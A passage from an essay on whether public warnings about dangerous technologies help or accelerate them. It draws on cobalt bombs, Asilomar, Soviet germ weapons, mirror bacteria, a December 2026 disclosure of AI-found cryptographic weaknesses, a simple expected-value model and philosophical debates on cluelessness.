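Many scientists were unimpressed by the warnings. According to Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, other well-informed physicists reacted with astonishment or distaste, pointing out that nobody knew how hydrogen bombs would work or exactly how much lasting radiation would kill a person. The physicist Robert Bacher wrote in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) that some of the frightening statements described events that were physically possible but too improbable to take seriously for the moment.

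There is no firm evidence that any state has built or tested a cobalt bomb. Britain put a small amount of cobalt in a bomb it tested in Australia in 1957, but only as a tracer to help measure the explosion. Governments may have studied the idea in secret, but they do not seem to have favored it.

The United States and the Soviet Union could probably have built the weapon Szilard described, since both had hydrogen bombs within a few years of the broadcast, and each feared the other. But Brown had noticed during the discussion that it would be easier to kill everybody than to kill only the enemy. Szilard agreed, since nobody could rely on the wind to keep the dust over one country. Ordinary hydrogen bombs already gave each side a terrible threat that it could aim. The superpowers did race to build those, but Truman had ordered work on them before the broadcast.

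### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium, but stopped when colleagues objected, according to The Sunday Post's *Letting the genome out of the bottle*. Within two years researchers had practical methods for this kind of work. In July 1974 a group led by Berg published a letter that, according to Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, called for an international moratorium. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that researchers were excited about possible drugs but also terrified that they might accidentally create new diseases.

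Scientists kept to the pause for about seven months. On 24 February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on how the work could restart. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and many experiments required weakened microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

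James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, opposed rules because he thought there was no danger and that people should get on with their experiments. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) says the participants eventually accepted restrictions because they feared the government would impose harsher ones.

The technology then advanced quickly. By 1978 engineered microbes were making human insulin. Cobb traces the later rapid growth of biotechnology to Asilomar, and agreed safety rules plausibly made the work easier to fund and defend. If so, the warning may have helped the technology's useful applications develop. But commercial interest had begun before the meeting. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to discover that Stanford and another Californian university had secretly sought a patent on a key technique.

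The organisers kept germ weapons off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew many participants were worried about these weapons but expected the subject to provoke an alarmist reaction, and they said the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had dealt with it. Susan Wright, a historian quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, suspects a more political motive. She argues that the meeting was meant to support voluntary controls the National Institutes of Health had already chosen, so the organisers had to avoid larger questions about military and industrial use. David Baltimore, another biologist at Asilomar, later admitted that they had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone would obey the treaty.

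### The dates of the Soviet decisions

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 while secretly expanding what became the largest germ-weapons programme in history. It also sent three scientists to Asilomar, and Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in the programme. Their involvement does not prove that American biologists' public warnings about dangerous new microbes gave the Soviet government the idea of making them.

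The Soviet programme began before Berg's letter, so the letter cannot have been its origin. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to use genetic engineering for weapons between 1969 and 1971. In 1970 or early 1971 Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Brezhnev, reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee urging it to apply modern biology to germ weapons. A secret edict followed in 1971, calling for a new organisation, Biopreparat, which a government order formally created in April 1974, three months before Berg's letter. *FROM THE PAGE* (Jacobsen, 2026) says the Russians started this research almost immediately after they signed the treaty, which is later than Zilinskas's dates but still about two years before the letter.

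These dates are less certain than the edict makes them seem. The Soviet documents remain classified, and Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with former weapons scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum, knew of it only from friends. But the dates would have to be wrong by several years for Berg's letter to have come first.

Some earlier Western publications did reach Soviet scientists. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov, recalled that a 1969 paper in *Nature* on isolating bacterial genes caught his attention, as did the news that Congress had granted $10 million for genetics. He learned from them that the field was advancing and that a rival government was funding it, but neither was a warning.

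Zilinskas also points to a 1970 article in an American army journal about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups, and to a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the Americans of working on "genetic weapons". He is sure that both reached Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme. The generals' article came out six years after the decision, so it could not have prompted it. The American article is a more plausible prompt, because Soviet officers tended to assume that a military journal needed official approval to print an idea, as a Soviet one would have.

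Ovchinnikov and Smirnov both had their own reasons to stress an American threat. Ovchinnikov saw Soviet biology falling behind and reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, although it fits what former colleagues said about him. Smirnov was defending his programme against officers who thought germ weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones.

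President Nixon publicly ended the American germ-weapons programme in November 1969, but security officers told Soviet scientists that it was continuing. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a secret programme through double agents. Soviet leaders intensified their own work in January 1973, at about the time such reports arrived. These false reports may have done more to accelerate germ weapons than anything biologists said in public.

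Asilomar could still have helped the programme grow, since the government issued further decrees in 1981 and 1985. But Soviet scientists could follow the technical advances in journals, and their government had been developing germ weapons since the 1920s, so by 1975 it did not need a warning to draw its attention to them.

### Bacteria in the mirror

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. Evolution could not turn an existing organism into one, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

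In December 2024 the journal *Science* published a warning by 38 scientists about mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that because immune systems identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, they would have trouble recognising mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also be unable to attack them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They called their analysis uncertain and thought the ability to make such bacteria was probably at least ten years away.

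"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in Science, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders refuse to support such projects, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was small. It proposed no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting drugs.

The idea was already public. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) dates the first warning to 1992. James Smith, one of the authors, told 80,000 Hours that others had mentioned the danger in passing but nobody had examined it properly until 2024. He said that perhaps ten people were working on it full-time. Any risk in publishing the article was therefore mainly an attention hazard.

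The article justifies speaking up on the grounds that the technology was still far off, which left a chance to prevent the danger before it existed. It does not discuss whether publicity might interest someone who wanted a weapon. In Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024), a co-author worries instead that the report might "add to a sense of fear related to biotechnology", but concludes that it is better to have such fears in the open. The group also released a 300-page technical report, which let other scientists check the argument but, as a long study of feasibility, revealed more than a warning alone would have.

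The Roots of Progress' *Biological risk from the mirror world* makes a better case for publicity, arguing that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it. Researchers with innocent motives had been using public money to work towards mirror life. In 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation gave the University of California, San Diego, and Yale nearly $4 million between them for research towards building mirror cells. The European Union and China had also funded projects. If everyone who saw the danger had kept quiet, scientists who had not seen it would have had no reason to stop.

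### Who stopped and who objected

Some of the warning's authors had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. Neal Devaraj of San Diego and Farren Isaacs of Yale, whose universities had the American grants, also signed the warning. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, synthetic biologists lost their enthusiasm as they discussed the idea with people from other fields. Several of the scientists most likely to build mirror bacteria had therefore accepted the warning in private before it was published.

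After publishing the warning, the scientists planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to the American immunologists' association (AAI, 2025). In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. Some of them drafted a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a workshop that examined the science and possible controls. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could increase the number of people able to attempt it.

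Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn it into lasting policy. In 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, still urged American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties, because both take a long time. As of July 2026, Ireland knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism, and experts estimated that the necessary advances were 10 to 30 years away. In November 2026, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* still called mirror life hypothetical, while describing a possible way to detect it.

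Several scientists thought the alarm about mirror life went beyond the evidence. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) put that question to experts. One answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, pointed out that a mirror bacterium would need an entire parallel biochemistry whose parts all worked together. He added that nobody knows whether it would survive or compete with other organisms outside a laboratory.

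That mirror bacteria are still years away is a good reason not to panic, but "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" had given much the same estimate and treated it as an opportunity to prevent the risk. Robinson's doubt about survival is a more serious objection, since a bacterium that could not live in the wild would not cause an ecological disaster. The paper answers that some common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which would feed a mirror version equally well. Nobody can test this by making a mirror bacterium and observing whether it survives.

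Other critics worried that the warning might harm useful research. A June 2026 debate, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), covered who was funding the warning. Governments had funded the early science, while much of the money for publicising the risk came from philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction. Such funders may give more weight to a remote catastrophe than a patient waiting for a drug would, though that does not make the warning wrong. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, preferred a few narrow prohibitions to sweeping rules. His concern for useful research had some basis, because by the end of 2025 a group of experts called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was warning that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create.

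### What these cases lacked

Cobalt bombs and mirror bacteria make poor weapons because they would probably kill the people who used them. Mirror bacteria would also have little use in peacetime, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them. By contrast, Frisch and Peierls described a bomb that Britain could drop on an enemy, and AI companies can sell what they build. Armies and drug companies both valued recombinant DNA and developed it quickly, but the Soviet government and the Californian universities had seen its value before Berg's letter. A group that wanted to kill everyone might still want mirror bacteria, so their lack of military value offers less protection against fanatics than against governments.

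Restraint is easier to arrange when few groups can build the technology. Berg could gather many of the leading researchers in one conference centre, and only a handful of laboratories had worked towards mirror life. But very few countries could have built an atomic bomb in the 1940s, and that did not prevent a race. Neither superpower had much to gain from being first to build a cobalt bomb, so both held back without any agreement.

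The biologists were warning about their own work, which probably mattered more. Berg and Adamala could each reduce the danger by stopping an experiment, whereas Szilard could not stop Truman. However, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could also have declined to build the technology that worried them, and went ahead because they believed someone else would build it anyway. The biologists could reasonably believe that no one else would make mirror life, since it was expensive, decades away and of little commercial use, and no rival was close to making it. Cobb lists "rejecting the inevitability of mirror life" among the aims of the 2025 Asilomar meeting.

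It is also too early to say that the warning about mirror life was harmless, because the technology is still far off. Nobody can race to build it yet because nobody knows how, and officials seldom fund a weapon they hear is decades away, as Szilard found in 1939. But the work may become much cheaper, and the article will still be in libraries, like the decades-old books that Zawahiri asked for in 1999.

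## Deciding whether to publish a warning

Someone who notices a danger early can't know whether a warning will turn out like the one about mirror bacteria, which no race has followed so far, or like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. They have to guess when deciding whether to speak up. Simple arithmetic shows which guesses matter most and how little past cases help improve them.

### Protection against acceleration

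Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of bringing protection worth *B*, and a probability *q* of bringing an acceleration that costs *A*. Its net value is

*pB* − *qA*.

Both probabilities refer to the difference the warning makes, so a vaccine that a government would have paid for anyway does not count towards *p*. *B* and *A* have to be in the same units, such as lives.

In an invented example, a scientist thinks a warning has a 20% chance (*p*) of bringing protection worth 100 units (*B*), and that an acceleration would do 150 units of harm (*A*). If the chance of acceleration (*q*) is 10%, the warning has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.10 × 150 = +5, and the scientist should publish. If the chance is 15%, the expected value is −2.5, and the scientist should keep quiet. Publishing has a positive expected value only when *q* is below *pB*/*A*, which is about 13.3% here.

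Nobody can measure *q* that precisely. Out of twenty similar warnings, two on average would accelerate development if *q* were 10%, and three if it were 15%. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 300 warnings, and somebody would have to establish whether each one caused an acceleration. Historians have perhaps a dozen well-known cases, remembered partly because of how they ended, and still disagree about most of them. The other numbers are hardly more certain. If *p* is 25% instead of 20%, the sign changes at *q* = 16.7%, and the scientist should publish whether *q* is 10% or 15%.

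The arithmetic is more useful when a case is far from the dividing line. If the scientist's best guess for *q* is 1%, the warning is worth +18.5, and it is still worth +5 if the true value is ten times higher. A person with a warning may also do better to change *p* and *q* than to estimate them, since both depend on how the warning reaches people.

### An early start

The formula also leaves out that a warning may let people start preparing sooner, even though it may bring the danger closer. Suppose that without a warning people would notice the danger and start preparing *s* years from now, and that a warning would make the danger arrive *d* years earlier. If preparations begin as soon as the warning appears, the warning adds *s* − *d* years of preparation.

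Suppose, in another invented case, that a new weapon is twelve years away and that without a warning nobody would notice the threat for eight years, leaving four years to prepare. A warning today would bring the weapon forward by three years but give people nine years to prepare. If the weapon were only three years away and people would notice it in one year anyway, they would have two years to prepare without a warning. A warning that brought the weapon forward by eighteen months would reduce that to a year and a half.

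This is a reason to warn early, but the extra years help little if people ignore the warning or don't know what to do with the time. In the first case, if people do nothing for the first six years after the warning, they have three years left, one fewer than they would have had without it. Most American spending on defence against germ weapons came after the anthrax letters of 2001, rather than soon after Cohen's warning in 1997.

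A warning can also be published when people are already making the changes it recommends. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that the world was already replacing its older encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, unless it undermined the replacements too.

### Whom to tell, how much and when

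Biologists have thought about these choices longer than most, because the same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists try to anticipate the danger before doing the work, consider how much the result would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the malicious ones. The first step is probably the most valuable and the easiest to neglect, because by the time a scientist has a frightening result, assistants, reviewers and funders may know about it too.

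A warning can go first to a very small audience. Crawford and colleagues observe that telling one key researcher, or publishing in an obscure subfield's journal, can sometimes bring almost all the benefit while avoiding most of the risk. This approach works when one person can act on the information. It would not have worked for mirror life, because researchers in several countries had to decide against building it.

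The number of people who are free to publish also matters. Suppose ten scientists each know of a danger that it would be better not to publicise, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that somebody does is about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and suggest that people in this position should defer to the group more than they otherwise would. The reverse problem arises if each of the ten can block publication, as an anxious funder or a government censor might, because they will then suppress many useful warnings that most of them think worth publishing.

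Withholding detail can hinder defenders. In 2013 American researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no antitoxin worked against it. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did. If the sequence had been published, somebody might have discovered this sooner, which would have made the report less alarming.

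It helps to publish a danger together with a way to defend against it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses scientists who assembled horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The scientists published their methods, and journalists spread the hazard efficiently by spelling out what those methods implied. Esvelt's article drew attention to the case again, but it would have taught a reader who wanted to cause harm little that newspapers had not already printed. He used the case to argue for better screening of DNA orders, since most firms that made DNA did not take part in the existing system. He proposed a defense that funders could pay for, an international network of servers that could check nearly every commercial order against a list of dangerous sequences, with encryption to keep the orders confidential.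 Scientific journals and funders could enforce it by boycotting firms that refused to join.

Computer security has the most settled routine for publishing warnings. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and agrees to keep it secret until it is fixed. Many researchers also set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the maker has acted. Without a deadline, a company could leave its customers exposed indefinitely to avoid embarrassment. Once the fix is available, the researcher normally publishes the details so that others can check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

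A software repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one. Users who don't install the repair promptly may then be in more danger than before. Reporting flaws to the maker still works reasonably well, because the maker can fix them and most customers can install the fix within days. Few other dangers meet these conditions. Nobody can send out a fix for a weakness in the human immune system, and a government that hears about a new weapon may decide to build it.

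### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Weak cryptography is harder to fix than a flawed program because no single company can repair it. Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic curves, two older families of public-key methods that each rely on a mathematical problem that seems to take too much work for ordinary computers to solve. A large quantum computer would solve both problems easily, so NIST, the American standards institute, published replacements in 2024. Banks, hospitals and armies have to make the change themselves, and some will take years.

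After months of secrecy, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found weaknesses. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been talking to the government since the summer about their models' unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

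The National Security Agency (NSA) was a sensible choice for the first warning because it protects the government's most sensitive networks and has the mathematicians to check such a finding. But it is also one of the world's largest codebreakers. By telling it first, the companies may have let it read other people's messages more easily for some months. A software maker has no comparable reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

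The secret began to leak in late November, at the same time as a different discovery. Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind the replacement standards. On 26 November *Nature* reported speculation about a devastating breakthrough. Then some respected cryptographers put up a website for a new review group and promised a statement. The group found no practical threat to the standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that a group created to calm people had fuelled the speculation, and wishes that everyone had waited for its verdict. But people could reasonably infer something from the group's sudden appearance, just as Flerov did from missing papers. A group that already published routine monthly reports would have revealed much less.

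Even an instruction to avoid the subject drew attention to it. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The report named several fields of mathematics he was worried about, which an outsider could treat as places to look. But the list was broad enough to include lattices, and the replacement standards based on lattices turned out to be unaffected.

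Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice of 2 December that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect a large share of web connections, were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. The agency still accepted RSA with long keys. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), took this to suggest that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem that RSA's security relies on.

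Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident. The agency had already recommended the same larger curves and RSA keys in earlier guidance, so he would have expected them in the advisory with or without a new attack. If Hurst is right, the agency's habit of repeating its advice protected the secret, because an adversary can learn much less from advice that has stayed the same for years than from a change.

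Defenders were unsure what to do first. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he and his colleagues had been briefed, without saying by whom, and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His warning was broader than Valsorda's. Eight large technology companies urged everyone to adopt the new standards "as soon as possible", according to reports collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Hours after the NSA's warning, coins were moved from four Bitcoin wallets that had been untouched for almost 17 years to newer, more secure kinds of address. Some owners may have been reacting to the news, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

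By 5 December, Cook (2026) reports in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, there was speculation that a new method had cut the strength of a 256-bit elliptic curve from 128 bits to about 85. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so an attack would take nearly nine trillion times less work. Breaking a key might still cost something like $100 million. If the rumour is true, mainly governments and very rich organisations could use the method, and they are also the most likely to have noticed the hints and to employ people who can interpret them.

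When Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement that day, they could no longer keep the existence of the weaknesses secret, so the alternative to publishing was more days of rumour. They corrected some misunderstandings by writing that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results, did not affect the replacement standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also told defenders to follow the NSA's advice, and said that they were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

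They also revealed that researchers at two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, because a rival laboratory now knows that the search can succeed and what kind of tool to use. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and even the exact dates of their discoveries, which would have helped a rival judge how capable a model it needed.

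The companies argue that others would have made the same discoveries anyway. They note that other countries have laboratories too, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two independent discoveries within a few months are decent evidence for this. If a third laboratory was about to find the same weaknesses, the warning can have sped it up only slightly. But the argument also implies that secrecy was riskier than the government seems to have assumed in the summer, because in each month of secrecy an adversary might have had the attack while defenders kept to their old timetable.

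Delay is particularly harmful here because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A bank that changes its encryption in 2028 can't protect what it sent in 2026. Bellovin points out that this matters far more to the NSA, which has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years, than to someone who wants to keep their shopping history private.

The companies seem to have made most of these choices well. They told someone who could act, named a defence that already existed and withheld the details that would have helped an attacker most. Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The public could check that work and learn from it. In December, outsiders had to trust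 two companies and a codebreaking agency about both the danger and the lack of immediate threat. It is much too early to tell whether anyone has since begun a search they would not otherwise have made.

### Are we clueless about the far future?

If a sincere attempt to prevent a catastrophe can bring it closer, and honest guesses fall on both sides of the dividing line, it is fair to ask whether anyone knows that trying to help the far future does good. Philosophers were arguing about a more general form of this problem before anyone blamed AI safety advocates for speeding up AI. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act can change who is born for centuries afterwards, and Lenman argues that if an act's rightness depends on all its consequences,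 we have hardly any idea which acts are right.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that many cases are less troubling than this. If you help a stranger across the road, you may delay a driver and so change which child he later conceives, and that child might become a tyrant. But the same could happen if you don't help. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and you can decide based on the benefit to the stranger. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

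Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and it is unclear how to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that saves children's lives. Saving them may affect the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

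Warnings are the complex kind of case because there are specific reasons to expect both harm and benefit. Zawahiri's message is evidence that publicity can interest terrorists in a weapon, and the researchers who gave up mirror bacteria are evidence that a warning can make people stop. These examples don't show how to weigh the harm against the benefit.

Some philosophers think a scientist who has to decide can still make a best guess, such as a 12% chance of acceleration, and act on it. Others think this is false precision and that the evidence supports only a range. With the values from the invented example, if *q* could be anything from 5% to 25%, the warning could be worth anything from +12.5 to −17.5.

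*Maximal Cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2021) considers a rule for choosing when you have a range of probabilities like this one. The rule lets you choose any option unless another is better on every probability in the range, so the scientist may publish or keep quiet. Mogensen argues that the same reasoning undermines much more ordinary judgements. Protecting children from malaria does far more visible good than granting wishes to sick children, but the unknown long-term effects of both are so large that the rule may not require a donor to prefer the first. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the rule.

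In a 2020 talk, *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term*, Greaves leaned towards a different response, which was to look for projects whose effects on the far future are more predictable. Reducing the risk of human extinction is the usual candidate, since extinction would be permanent. But the history of AI companies casts doubt on this answer, because people who wanted to reduce that risk helped to start a laboratory that probably made powerful language models arrive sooner. Aiming directly at the far future did not make it easier for them to predict whether their effect would be good or bad.

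A defender can reply that it is harder to tell in some cases than in others whether a warning would do more good than harm. In the invented example, if *q* lies between 0.1% and 2%, the warning is worth between +17 and almost +20, so the scientist should publish even on Mogensen's rule. The scientists who warned about mirror life were perhaps closer to this position, since no government had an obvious use for such bacteria and nobody could make them soon. Someone may be clueless about whether founding another careful AI company would help and still have good grounds for judging a warning about mirror bacteria.

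Critics can object that such a narrow range leaves out effects nobody has thought of. OpenAI's founders did not foresee in 2015 that they would succeed with language models, so any range they wrote down then for the effects of starting the company would probably have omitted the main one. A defender of the narrow range might assume that unimagined effects are as likely to be good as bad, which would make them a case of simple cluelessness, but people who have watched well-meant plans go wrong may not share that assumption.

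Cluelessness doesn't favour silence either. In the formula, keeping quiet is worth *qA* − *pB* compared with publishing, so someone who can't tell whether publishing would do more good than harm can't tell whether silence would be better. Had the scientists who studied mirror bacteria said nothing, public funders might have kept funding work towards them. Silence also depends on everyone else staying silent, and someone else may publish with more detail and no defence.

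A person who keeps quiet for a month can still publish, but nobody can withdraw a warning that has reached the newspapers. This favours starting with a small audience when it is unclear whether publishing would do more good than harm, provided that a delay would not be dangerous and somebody has set a date to reconsider. The date matters because an official warned in secret has little reason to act quickly if nobody else can find out.
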